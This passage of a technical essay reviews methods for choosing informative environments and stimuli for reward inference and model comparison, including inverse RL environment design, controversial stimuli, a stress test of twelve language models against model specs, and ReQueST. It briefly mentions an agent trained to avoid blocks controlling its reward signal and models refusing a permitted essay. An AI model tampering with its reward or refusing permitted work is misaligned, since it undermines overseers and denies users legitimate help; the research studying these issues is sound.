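After three rounds, ED-BIRL had located all three goals and most of the lava. Learning from one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. Random mazes, in which each square had a 0.3 probability of containing an obstacle, also didn't reveal all the goals. Some of them trapped the expert, so its behavior carried no information. On another layout, eight random mazes still didn't reveal all the goals, even though the researchers had excluded mazes that trapped the expert.

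These mazes are illustrations, but the paper also gives averages over five randomly generated problems with 50 states and 4 actions each. The researchers tested the learned rewards in 500 environments with altered transitions. In every round, ED-BIRL's rewards led to smaller losses than those learned from randomly chosen environments or a fixed environment.

### Trained policies in place of optimal ones

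ED-AIRL, the method for large or continuous environments, cannot tabulate values. It infers rewards with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains one network to tell the expert's runs from a generated policy's, trains the policy to make this harder, and extracts a reward from the first network. ED-AIRL makes one reward estimate from each environment visited so far and another, its best guess, from all the data together. The single-environment estimates, weighted equally, replace the Bayesian belief.

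An algorithm in the paper's appendix sets out how ED-AIRL scores a candidate environment:

1. Train a policy in that environment on the best-guess reward.
2. Measure how much reward this policy collects according to each separate estimate.
3. For each separate estimate, train a new policy in the same environment and treat its total as the optimal one.
4. Subtract the totals in step 2 from those in step 3 and add up the differences.

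The researchers therefore used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train new policies as stand-ins for the optimal ones. Each policy trains in the environment where it is scored, so it does not encounter the off-distribution states that make less compute-intensive surrogates fail. If fully trained, the policies would count as reference predictions.

Incomplete or unlucky training enters the score in two places. Let g be the reward that the policy for one estimate misses compared with an exact optimum. Let h be the additional reward, by the same estimate, that the best-guess policy loses because its own training was imperfect. Then

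estimated loss = exact loss + h − g.

Searching for the highest score favors environments where h is large, meaning that training on the best guess went badly while training on the separate estimates went well. It passes over environments where g is large, even though the expert might reveal a lot there.

The reward estimates are another source of error. In one example from the appendix, the expert collected three targets in the order right, middle, left. AIRL learned a reward for following that order, which could penalize an agent for collecting the other targets when the right-hand one is out of reach. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe AIRL's inference as unstable. Part of the regret between two estimates may therefore come from how AIRL fitted them rather than from real uncertainty about what the expert wants.

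This is clearest when ED-AIRL chooses its second environment. It has data from only one environment, so the best guess and the single separate estimate are both estimates of the same reward from the same runs. The appendix recommends scoring by the absolute loss in this round. With exact planning, taking the absolute value would change nothing, because no policy can beat the optimal one. It matters only if the policy trained on an estimate collects less reward, as measured by that estimate, than the policy trained on the best guess, in which case a failed training run raises the environment's score.

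Scoring errors do less damage here than in the mirror room, where the researcher used the same faulty surrogate to choose the test and to interpret it. After choosing an environment, ED-AIRL discards its scoring policies and fits the reward to the expert's actual behavior there. An inaccurate score can waste a set of demonstrations, but it does not directly distort the inferred reward.

This training takes a lot of compute. The number of scoring runs grows with the square of the number of rounds, because every round adds another reward estimate. The researchers therefore scored only 10 randomly drawn candidates per round in a continuous maze and 5 in the other tasks. Even so, choosing ten environments in the maze takes up to 540 policy-training runs. The small pools also limit the optimizer's curse.

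### Chosen environments against random ones

The experiments used the continuous maze and four simulated robots. For each task, the researchers built 20 demonstration environments for the methods to choose from and 10 held-out test environments. They varied the walls in the maze, and gravity and body features for the robots. Each method received 50 expert runs. The researchers then trained new policies on the learned rewards and scored them by the true reward, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert. Each cell gives the average score in the demonstration environments, then in the test environments.

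| Task | Chosen by regret | Chosen at random | Base environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 68 / 71 | 52 / 53 | 33 / 52 |
| Hopper | 63 / 52 | 59 / 56 | 38 / 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 40 / 35 | 40 / 40 | 29 / 16 |
| Swimmer | 80 / 69 | 45 / 53 | 40 / 44 |
| Ant | −71 / −86 | −73 / −95 | −73 / −97 |

Using several environments worked better than using one in every task except Ant, where all three methods failed. The evidence that choosing environments by regret works better than choosing them at random is weaker. It comes from the continuous maze and Swimmer. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, random choice had slightly higher test averages. The averages cover only five runs for the maze and ten for each robot. Even the largest advantage, 35 points on Swimmer's demonstration set, is about 1.8 times its standard error.

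These scores are also an indirect measure of whether a method found the right reward. Behavioral cloning, which copies the expert's actions and infers no reward, scored 124 and 130 on Swimmer.

### Environments where nothing can be achieved

A search for difficult environments can select impossible ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that regret avoids this because it compares a policy's reward with the best achievable in the same environment. If a wall blocks every goal, even the best policy collects no reward, so the regret is zero.

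The continuous maze experiment included a test of this. In one of the 20 demonstration environments, the agent could not move. ED-AIRL avoided that environment in all five runs, along with another uninformative one and one that closely resembled the base environment. So the argument held with trained policies, at least in these cases.

However, the disabled agent is the easiest case. The learned rewards depend only on the agent's state, so when the agent is disabled, every policy collects the same total no matter how badly it was trained, and training errors cancel exactly. These errors do not cancel in an uninformative but difficult environment.

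Suppose a candidate maze is a long corridor with one goal at the end, and both the best guess and the only other estimate value that goal at 1. With exact planning, the regret is zero. If training finds the goal in 70 percent of runs, there is a 21 percent chance that the policy for the other estimate finds it and the best-guess policy doesn't, which gives an estimated loss of 1. Among ten such corridors, at least one gets this loss 91 percent of the time, or 99.6 percent of the time with absolute losses.

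Replacing the training runs with a learned value function, a network that predicts future reward, would save computation but weaken the argument further. Researchers who design training curricula for agents face the same estimation problem. They look for levels with high regret, the gap in performance between an optimal agent and the current one, and they usually have to estimate it. Their regret concerns an agent's skill and not its goal, so their results apply here only by analogy.

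One common estimate of regret takes the highest total reward the agent has ever achieved on a level and subtracts the value network's average prediction over the run. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) proposed it to reduce the bias of an earlier estimate, which depended on the agent's current policy and which the paper calls "highly biased". Impossible levels still score low, because their highest total is zero. But a level that the agent always solves for a reward of 1 scores 0.3 if the network predicts 0.7, although its true regret is near zero.

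Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found a similar pattern in a simulated robot-navigation task. Across 2,500 levels, the regret estimate correlated slightly with the agent's success rate, but not with a measure that is highest for levels the agent solves half the time. The researchers suspect that poor value predictions are the cause. True regret worked well in settings where they could compute it, so the weakness was in the approximation.

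A lower bound on regret can fail in the same way. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) derives such a bound from the true value function and notes that the bound may not hold if a learned value function overestimates the value of a state.

Some kinds of error leave useless environments with a score of zero. Villin and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the earlier *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure an environment's information by how sensitive its optimal policy is to changes in the reward. After their warm-up phase, the estimated information is within a constant factor of the true amount, so an environment with no information still scores zero. A failed training run, by contrast, adds to the score. Their bound on the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n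 after n rounds, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments, a guarantee the earlier paper lacked. Their proofs assume that rewards are linear in known features and take optimal values as given, so they do not cover surrogate error.

### Tests simple enough to predict by hand

Amin and Singh show that a researcher with complete control over the environment can avoid difficult predictions. They pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the partner state. An optimal agent's choice shows which state in the pair has the higher reward. The researcher can test all pairs at once in a single environment, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.

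Every remaining state then offers a choice between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent prefers to stay, the state is worth at least as much as the gamble. A binary search over α finds the value of every state in parallel. For d states and a precision of ε, the number of environments needed grows with log(d/ε). With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

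Each choice in these environments is simple enough to predict without a planner, and therefore without a surrogate. But the method requires an agent that acts optimally under transition rules unlike any it may have trained on.

When a researcher can change the environment only by adding walls, Amin and Singh choose the maze that eliminates the most candidate rewards in the worst case. They tested this on 10-by-10 grids with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth 0. In each round, they compared 10 random mazes using 1,000 sampled rewards. After 25 rounds, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods. Their method reached 0.97 after 16 rounds. With a single maze, the lowest average error was above 5. They assumed that the agent was optimal and gave the learner its complete policy.

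### Driving scenes where a reward fails

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a system that chooses environments to help a person write a reward function. The designer writes a reward that works in some driving scenes, the system proposes a scene that should be informative about what the designer wants, and the designer revises the reward. The system learns from the revised reward rather than from an agent's behavior, but it still has to predict how a car would drive under many candidate rewards.

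To choose a scene, it compares 64 candidates using 500 sampled rewards, which requires solving 32,000 planning problems. Its planner improves each trajectory with 200 steps of gradient-based optimization. At the reported speed of 2.57 trajectories per second, solving the problems one at a time would take about three and a half hours, but planning 500 trajectories in parallel reduces the whole step to 4 minutes. The planner can use gradients because the car's dynamics and the reward are differentiable, which is not true of planning problems in general.

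He and Dragan checked whether the proposed scenes were real edge cases. With simulated designers, whose true reward they knew, they divided the regret in the proposed scene by the average regret in the scenes where the car would later drive. Scenes proposed by their method had a higher ratio than scenes chosen at random or by a rule that picked the most crowded ones. In a study with 14 robotics experts, the method also led to rewards that produced fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road.

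Neither check distinguishes a faulty reward from a faulty plan. If the optimizer gets stuck on a poor trajectory in some scene, the car drives badly there whatever the reward, and the scene can look like an edge case. He and Dragan say they assume that planning succeeds so they can focus on the reward.

None of these papers measured selection for surrogate error. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh, and He and Dragan all compare their chosen environments with random ones, but none compares the chosen environments' scores with more accurate ones. He and Dragan mention learned planners as future work that could make their method faster. Such planners would be surrogates, and the method would use them in exactly the unusual scenes it was searching for.

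## Images made to split neural networks: when the predictor is the hypothesis

A search for tests can select for surrogate error only if it uses surrogates. When the network that makes the predictions is itself the hypothesis, its strange predictions in strange tests are part of what the researcher wants to find out. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) compared neural networks and other image classifiers as models of how people recognize handwritten digits and objects in small photographs. Ordinary digits hardly separated the nine digit models, since each misclassified less than 4 percent of them. The researchers therefore made controversial stimuli, images that two models confidently classify differently, and asked people what they saw.

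### Searching for an image that splits two models

Take two models, A and B, and two digits, 3 and 7. The search looks for an image in which A detects a 3 but no 7, and B detects a 7 but no 3. The controversiality score of an image x is the smallest of four numbers:

c(x) = min { p_A(3 | x), 1 − p_A(7 | x), p_B(7 | x), 1 − p_B(3 | x) }.

Each p is a model's probability that the digit is present. The ten probabilities need not add up to 1, because a person may see two digits in an image or none. If A gives 0.95 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 7, and B gives 0.8 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, the score is 0.8. If B instead gives 0.9 for a 3, the score can't exceed 0.1. Because the score is a minimum, high confidence in one model can't offset uncertainty in the other. Golan and colleagues preferred expected information gain in principle, but considered it too difficult to compute for such models without strong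 assumptions.

The researchers first had to calibrate the models, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Each model produces a log-odds value l for each digit, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−l)) turns into a probability. They replaced l with al + b, using the same a and b for all ten digits, and chose a and b to best fit the labels of ordinary test images. This changes a model's confidence but not which digit it ranks first. Since the fit used only ordinary digits, it doesn't show whether the confidence is justified on other images.

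The search then ran as follows:

1. Start with an image of random gray pixels.
2. Estimate how the score responds to changes in the image, by making small changes in both directions and comparing the results.
3. Change the image in the direction that raises the score, using the best of several step sizes.
4. Repeat until the score stops rising, then continue with finer changes.
5. If the final score is below 0.85, start again from new noise, up to five times. Discard images that score below 0.75.

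A strict minimum depends on only one of its four terms at a time, so the search maximized a smooth approximation and brought it closer to the strict minimum in three stages.

A poor search may miss controversial images, but it can't produce a false disagreement, because the final score comes from the two models themselves. In the terms used earlier for goals, the score measures true disagreement, so a longer search finds images on which the two hypotheses actually differ more.

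### What thirty people saw

Nine models form 36 pairs, and the researchers searched for 90 images per pair, one for every ordered combination of two different digits. For each pair, they kept the 20 images with the highest total score, subject to every digit being a target equally often. They showed these 720 synthetic images and 100 ordinary digits to 30 people, who rated the probability that each of the ten digits was present. Each model's score is the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings, averaged over people.

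Most of the models were discriminative, meaning they learn only to map images to labels. A generative model learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for the image. There were two generative models: Analysis by Synthesis, which has a separate neural network for each digit, and one that compares the pixels with stored examples. A capsule network appeared twice, once with its usual output and once with an output based on how well it could reconstruct the image as each digit. "Adversarially trained" networks learned from images altered to mislead them, with the size of the alteration capped by one of two limits.

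| Model | All images | Synthetic | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis by Synthesis (generative) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Capsule network, reconstruction output | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Pixel comparison (generative) | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Adversarially trained, total change limited | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Small VGG, also trained on non-digits | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
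| Capsule network, usual output | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Adversarially trained, change per pixel limited | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Small VGG (standard feedforward network) | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Analysis by Synthesis came first overall but second to last on ordinary digits. The overall ranking mostly reflects the synthetic images, which made up 88 percent of the set. No model predicted people's ratings as well as the other participants' average ratings did.

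When both models in a pair were discriminative, the search often produced an image that looked meaningless to people but in which each model confidently detected a different digit. Golan and colleagues counted these images as evidence against both models. To test whether the models failed because they had never had to reject anything, the researchers trained one small network on a set in which four fifths of the images were letters, scrambled digits and patches of photographs. The network still detected digits in images that people couldn't read. When one model in the pair was generative or used the reconstruction output, the image nearly always showed a recognizable digit, which was the one that model detected.

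A second experiment tested seven models that classify small photographs into ten categories. It involved 60 people over two rounds, each with new synthetic images. A hybrid of the discriminative and generative approaches scored highest, at 0.43, followed by two adversarially trained networks at 0.39 and 0.37. On the synthetic images alone, the hybrid's lead over those two was not statistically significant.

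In pilot runs for this experiment, some participants rated every category zero for every unnatural image. The researchers then told participants to give at least 25 percent to any category an image reminded them of, and offered a bonus for detecting hard-to-recognize objects. So how often people report seeing nothing depends partly on how the researcher asks.

### The same image as evidence about a goal

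Suppose network A gives a patch of noise a probability of 0.95 of containing a 3 and 0.05 of containing a 7, but people who look at the patch see no digit. The hypothesis that people recognize digits the way network A does gives this response a probability of at most 0.05, so the result is strong evidence against the hypothesis.

Now suppose an agent sorts printed cards, and a researcher wants to know whether its goal is to collect 3s or 7s. The researcher uses network A as a surrogate for both goals, predicting that the agent picks up a card if A detects the digit the agent collects. For a card with the noise patch, the surrogate predicts a 0.95 probability that the agent picks it up under "collect 3s" and 0.05 under "collect 7s". The predicted disagreement is 0.9, so the card looks like an excellent test. The agent leaves the card alone, and a researcher who trusts the surrogate shifts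 the odds by a factor of 19 against "collect 3s".

But there is no 3 on the card. An agent that wants 3s and reads digits as well as people do would leave it, and so would one that wants 7s. The true disagreement is therefore 0, and the odds shouldn't move. The same image, network output and response would show that network A fails as a hypothesis about human vision, but they don't count against the hypothesis "collect 3s", because only the surrogate was wrong and the agent did what that goal implies.

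Golan and colleagues point out that if two models disagree about an image, at least one of them must be wrong. The same is true of two surrogates, but an error in a surrogate doesn't make the goal it stands for any less likely.

The two settings therefore call for treating unfamiliar tests in opposite ways. Golan and colleagues put no limit on how strange an image could become, because they wanted to know whether the models generalize as people do to images unlike their training data. Surrogates are least reliable on unfamiliar tests, so some methods penalize synthetic tests that look unrealistic.

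Whether a network is the hypothesis or a stand-in depends on what the researcher claims. The digit experiment used one trained copy of each model. If the claim is about that particular copy, its quirks are part of the hypothesis, but if the claim is that human vision is partly generative, each copy stands in for a class of possible networks, and some of its quirks may be accidents of one training run. Golan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing several copies of each model. Their ranking of the nine models is therefore better supported than their tentative conclusion about generative vision.

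### Holding one model still

The idea of making images on which models disagree is older. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) applied it to models that give each image a single number, such as its contrast or quality. The method makes two versions of an image, one with the highest possible score from one model and one with the lowest, while keeping the other model's score the same. If people see a clear difference between the two versions, the model that gave them equal scores is wrong. The researcher then swaps the models' roles.

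Their simplest example is a bright square on a darker background. In one model, perceived contrast is the difference in brightness between the two. In the other, it is that difference divided by the brightness of the background. Suppose brightness runs from 10 to 100, and start with a background of 20 and a square of 40, so the first model gives 20 and the second gives 1. A background of 10 with a square of 30 and a background of 80 with a square of 100 both keep the first model's value at 20, but the second model gives 2 and 0.25. A background of 10 with a square of 20 and a background of 50 with a square of 100 both keep the second model's value at 1, but the first model gives 10 and 50. People only have to say which image in each pair has more contrast.

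Wang and Simoncelli used real photographs to compare two measures of image distortion. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between pixels, while the structural similarity index compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. Five people, one of them an author, judged 200 pairs of images. At medium and high distortion, they could easily tell apart images with the same mean squared error, but they were much less consistent in telling apart images with the same structural similarity. Structural similarity was therefore the better model, although it also failed in places.

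The search can get stuck before it reaches the most extreme image. Wang and Simoncelli note that if people can't tell the resulting pair apart, this may mean very little, but if they can, it still refutes the model that rated the two images equal. They also say that when a model fails on a highly unnatural image, one could restrict the range of images it is supposed to cover rather than reject the model.

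Later versions select images from a large collection instead of making them. *Group MAD Competition* (Ma et al., 2016) compared 16 models of image quality on pairs drawn from 94,880 distorted photographs. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) extended the approach to image classifiers. The image collection can be as large as the researcher likes, as long as running the classifiers takes little computation.

### Sentences that language models rank differently

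Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) applied the method to text in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*. They compared nine language models, ranging from tables of two-word frequencies to OpenAI's 2019 network GPT-2. One hundred people read pairs of eight-word sentences and chose the one they thought they would be more likely to encounter.

The models predicted people's choices about equally well on random pairs of sentences from Reddit. The researchers then searched the same kind of text for pairs that two models ranked in opposite order, and on these the models' accuracy differed widely. Replacing words to increase the conflict widened the differences further, and the three weakest models now did worse than guessing, agreeing with people less than half the time. GPT-2 did best overall, but it gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope"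 a higher probability than "You can reach his stories on an instant". All ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence.

The most direct evidence of failure came from pairing a natural sentence with an altered version to which a model assigned at least as high a probability. People tended to prefer the natural sentence, and every model's accuracy on these pairs was below chance. All nine models are small and old by 2026 standards, so their ranking is mainly of historical interest. Their age doesn't affect the finding that controversial pairs exposed differences that random pairs of ordinary sentences had hidden.

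Four of the models, BERT and three similar networks, predict missing words from the words on both sides, so they don't define a single probability for a whole sentence. The probability depends on the order in which one fills in the words. The researchers used the average log probability over 100 random orders as an estimate, and they acknowledge that a poor estimate could explain some of these models' failures.

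To check, they made sentences on which their estimate and a popular alternative disagreed for the same network. People's choices clearly favored their estimate, although the alternative had been slightly better on random pairs. This test shows which estimate matches people better, but not which represents the network more accurately, because there is no exact sentence probability to compare them with.

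### Twelve real models and an automatic grader

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) ran the actual models on every test and compared their answers. A model spec is a document that sets out how a developer's models should behave. The paper looked for situations that specs leave unclear, on the theory that models trained on unclear rules will act differently from one another.

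They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "business optimization" and "task adherence", and had language models write user requests that force a choice between the two. Adding variants that lean toward one value brought the total to more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI produced nearly five million responses to them.

This procedure uses the models' actual responses rather than a surrogate for their behavior, but the responses are text and have to be converted into numbers. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers for each of the two values, from 0 (extremely opposed) to 6 (extremely in favor). A language model then placed all twelve responses on both scales. The disagreement score is the larger of the two scales' standard deviations across the twelve responses. Zhang and colleagues treated 1.5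 or more as high disagreement, which guarantees that at least two responses are 3 or more points apart. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

The grader now stands in for a careful reader of the responses, and if it misgrades one, the error is not evidence about the model that wrote it. A search for high disagreement favors scenarios with such errors, just as a search with surrogates does. When the researchers removed near-duplicates, they also favored the scenarios with higher scores, which gives errors that raise the score a second chance to be selected.

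How much this matters depends on the number of models compared. Suppose all responses to a scenario deserve the same placement, and the grader gets 60 percent of placements right, misses 30 percent by one point and misses 10 percent by two. Suppose also that the errors are independent and can go in either direction. With two models, about 7 percent of scenarios would reach the threshold by mistake, or some 20,000 out of 300,000. With all twelve, fewer than 1 in 1,000 would. Random grading errors are therefore a bigger concern for the study's comparisons of two models, such as Claude 4 Opus with Claude 4 Sonnet, than for its list of scenarios that divide all twelve.

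Systematic errors don't average out in this way. An error common to all the placements cancels, as it does between two surrogates, but a scale that spreads trivial differences over several points raises the standard deviation across all twelve models. The grading prompt also includes each model's name, so a model's reputation could influence its placement. This could affect the finding that Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often gave responses far from the rest, because outliers are identified from the same placements. The formula uses only one response per model, so some of the disagreement may be variation that would also appear if the same model answered twice.

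The paper reports no human check of these placements, but it does include a partly independent check. Three language models judged whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published spec, which was then the only detailed spec available to the public. They judged each response separately, without the disagreement scores. The table gives the majority verdicts for 1,000 scenarios of each kind, with "ambiguous" counted as a failure.

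| Scenarios | All five responses pass | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The three rows differ, so the disagreement scores are not only grading noise. Zhang and colleagues also argue that when five different answers all fail, the spec is probably at fault, since a clear spec would usually permit at least one of them. Some of their examples support this, such as requests where helping breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions.

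The size of the effect is less certain, because the judges often disagreed. Any two judges gave the same verdict 68 to 77 percent of the time. Their overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among the scenarios with the highest disagreement, all five responses failed in 9.7 percent of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4 percent if a single judge's objection was enough.

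One disputed response was a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request. The judge o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected to the omission. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such conflicts to different readings of the spec and use the conflicts to find unclear passages in it. The judges are also among the twelve models in the study, and o3 judged some of its own responses, so the judges may share blind spots with the models they assess.

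Disagreement also can't reveal a fault that all the models share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so their disagreement was low. The study still classed the refusals as violations of the spec, which instructs models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

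## Penalizing unfamiliar states: the ReQueST experiments

ReQueST, a method for learning what a user wants, penalizes invented situations that look unrealistic. A search for tests could do the same to avoid surrogate error. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* and varied the strength of the penalty in three domains.

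### Invented behavior for a user to label

ReQueST trains a reward model to predict whether the user would call a situation good, unsafe or neutral. Because the situations that matter most may be rare or dangerous, the method generates hypothetical trajectories, which are short sequences of states and actions, and the user labels every step.

The reward model is an ensemble of four neural networks that learn from the same labels but start from different random weights. For a trajectory τ, their disagreement is

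J(τ) = average over steps of (1/m) Σ KL( pᵢ ‖ p̄ ),

where m is the number of networks, pᵢ is the prediction of network i for that step, p̄ is the average of all m predictions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The search looks for the trajectory that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

Here p(τ) is the likelihood of the trajectory under a generative model that has learned from recorded behavior what states and transitions normally look like. The weight λ sets how much realism counts. Suppose two networks give "good" a probability of 0.9 and the other two give it 0.1, so J is 0.53 bits. With λ at 0.1, this trajectory scores lower than one on which all four networks agree if it is more than about 40 times less likely.

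The full algorithm is:

1. Record behavior in the training environment, and fit the generative model to it. Reddy and colleagues used random actions for this.
2. Train the reward model on a few labeled demonstrations.
3. Synthesize one trajectory for each of four objectives: the most disagreement, the highest predicted reward, the lowest predicted reward, and the greatest distance from trajectories the user has already labeled. Each objective includes the term λ log p(τ).
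4. Ask the user to label every step.
5. Retrain the networks on all the labels and return to step 3, until the user is satisfied with the reward model.
6. Deploy an agent that plans with the learned rewards.

Maximizing predicted reward exposes situations that the model wrongly considers good, while minimizing it supplies examples of unsafe ones.

### The best penalty in three domains

Reddy and colleagues compared several values of λ. The strictest, λ = ∞, is a hard constraint. The search can choose only the starting state and the actions, and the learned dynamics model generates every later state. At finite values, the search can also change later states directly, so a trajectory can contain jumps that are impossible in the environment.

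| Domain | Training and test conditions | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Training on 5 to 9, test on 0 to 4 | Intermediate λ |
| Navigation on a flat map | Agent starts in opposite corners | λ = 0 |
| Car racing video game | Same in both | λ = ∞ |

In the navigation task, the agent has to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. It starts far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. Each invented trajectory had a single step, and the agent can move at most 0.01 per step on a map one unit wide, so under the hard constraint the user would see only states right next to the training start. Reddy and colleagues designed the task this way as a sanity check, and tried only λ = 0 and λ = ∞. With λ = 0, the reward model learned to recognize every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained by querying the user about real trajectories from the training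 environment failed 75 percent of the time.

The digit result comes from an unusually favorable setup. The generative model had trained on all ten digits, so the penalty could favor clean-looking images without treating 0 to 4 as unfamiliar. If the generative model had trained only on 5 to 9, the digits in the data available to the reward model, the same penalty might have discouraged images of 0 to 4, which the reward model needed to learn.

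In car racing, the search produced incomprehensible trajectories even at high finite values of λ. Reddy and colleagues had to add further restrictions, such as starting every trajectory from a real recorded state. Exploring unfamiliar states was also less useful here, because the test conditions were the same as in training.

The evidence behind these comparisons is thin, with three random seeds per setting and only simulated users. For digits, the "user" was a nearest-neighbor classifier, which returns a digit for any image, even one a person would find meaningless. The comparisons also used several objectives at once, so they do not isolate the effect of λ on the search for disagreement. In a separate experiment that removed one objective at a time, removing disagreement hurt performance on digits and navigation, but in car racing, removing the objective that seeks the lowest reward hurt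 most.

When the researchers tested the digit and navigation models under their training conditions, ReQueST did no better than labeling real trajectories, and sometimes worse. Inventing unfamiliar situations helped because the agent would later meet them.

### Trials with people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, without touching two blocks that controlled its reward signal. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arenas to supply data for the dynamics model. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching generated clips and drawing a curve to rate each moment.

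In the arena with the edge, ReQueST training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and contractors' mistakes caused all of the ReQueST falls. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. The standard agent ate all three, but after falling more than 900 times.

This trial did not test clips chosen to maximize disagreement, the part of ReQueST that matters most for choosing tests. The contractor labeled 500 clips of random actions and 200 clips chosen to maximize or minimize predicted reward. Rahtz and colleagues also did not vary λ. Their search changed only the actions and let the dynamics model determine the states, which corresponds to the strictest setting of λ.

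The trial also showed that a learned model of the environment can be wrong. If the first frame of an episode did not show the blocks, the dynamics model generated them in arbitrary places. Rahtz and colleagues concluded that their models did not match the real arenas closely enough, or stay coherent for long enough, to check an agent's safety by simulation alone.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) continues this line of work with a method named DROPJ. Like ReQueST, DROPJ learns a model of the environment from recorded behavior and uses it to generate trajectories. But it generates them in one shot, and people compare the trajectories and justify their preferences instead of scoring each step.

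### Why a label corrects more than an action

Suppose the four networks in ReQueST disagree about a purple room because none of them was trained on one. The user labels it "unsafe", and retraining on that label removes the disagreement. The label is what the networks should have predicted, so a search that finds their errors is useful as long as the user understands what is on the screen.

Suppose a researcher places an agent in the purple room. The surrogate for "go to green" predicts that it will go right, and the surrogate for "go left" predicts that it will go left. The agent goes left. It may want to go left, or it may want to go to green and the surrogate for that goal is wrong about purple rooms. The researcher can't tell which from the action, because it shows what one agent with an unknown goal did, while each surrogate predicts what an agent with a particular goal would do. Checking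 a surrogate's prediction requires a reference computation. If the action contradicts every surrogate, the researcher at least learns that one of them is wrong or that the true goal is missing from the list.

The penalty therefore has a different purpose in each setting. In ReQueST, it keeps the trajectories understandable and close to what the agent will later encounter, and a poor choice wastes a label. In goal inference, it would have to keep out false evidence. The best values of λ in ReQueST's three domains do not apply to goal inference. With λ = 0, which the navigation task needed, a search for tests would have no protection against surrogate error.

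### When a penalized score is a lower bound

A penalty discourages strange tests. If it is at least as large as the surrogate error, it also ensures that the penalized score never exceeds the true disagreement. The derivation below follows one in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recorded experience.

Let ε₁(x) be the total variation distance between the surrogate's prediction and the reference prediction for the first goal in test x, and let ε₂(x) be the same for the second goal. Write D_q(x) for predicted disagreement and D_p(x) for true disagreement. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two predictions is never longer than a detour through other predictions:

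D_q(x) ≤ ε₁(x) + D_p(x) + ε₂(x).

The researcher does not know the two errors, but may have a number u(x) that is at least as large as their sum. In that case

L(x) = D_q(x) − u(x) ≤ D_p(x).

In the mirror room, predicted disagreement was 0.7 and the surrogate for "go to green" was wrong by 0.7. Any valid u is at least 0.7 there, so the penalized score is at most 0, which is the true disagreement.

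The bound also limits how much the researcher can lose by choosing the test x̂ with the highest L. For every other test x,

D_p(x̂) ≥ L(x̂) ≥ L(x) ≥ D_p(x) − 2u(x).

The last step uses the triangle inequality again, this time to show that the surrogates cannot understate the true disagreement by more than u(x).

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) proves a guarantee of the same form for agents that plan with a learned dynamics model. Such an agent tends to head for states where the model wrongly predicts high rewards. MOPO subtracts λu(s, a) from the reward for action a in state s, where u is at least as large as the model's error there. An agent's total reward under the penalized model is then a lower bound on its real total. The best policy under the penalized model also has a real total that falls short of any other policy's by at most twice the penalty the other policy accumulates.

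In the strict version of this penalty, λ is 99 if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and each later step counts 1 percent less than the one before. An error of 0.01, measured as the summed absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, then reduces the reward for that step by 0.99, almost the largest reward available.

### The calibration that the bound needs

The bound holds only if u(x) exceeds the error in every test that could rank first. Suppose the error in each predicted gap is normal with a known standard deviation. For a test picked in advance, a penalty of 1.6 standard deviations covers the overestimate 95 percent of the time. Covering the overestimates in all of 1,000 independent tests with 95 percent probability takes a penalty of about 3.9 standard deviations. Errors in the standard deviation make this worse, because the search favors tests whose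 uncertainty is understated.

Yu and colleagues had no estimate that met this requirement. Instead, they trained an ensemble of dynamics models, each of which outputs a mean and a spread for the next state, and used the largest spread as u. They acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they leave λ for the user to choose.

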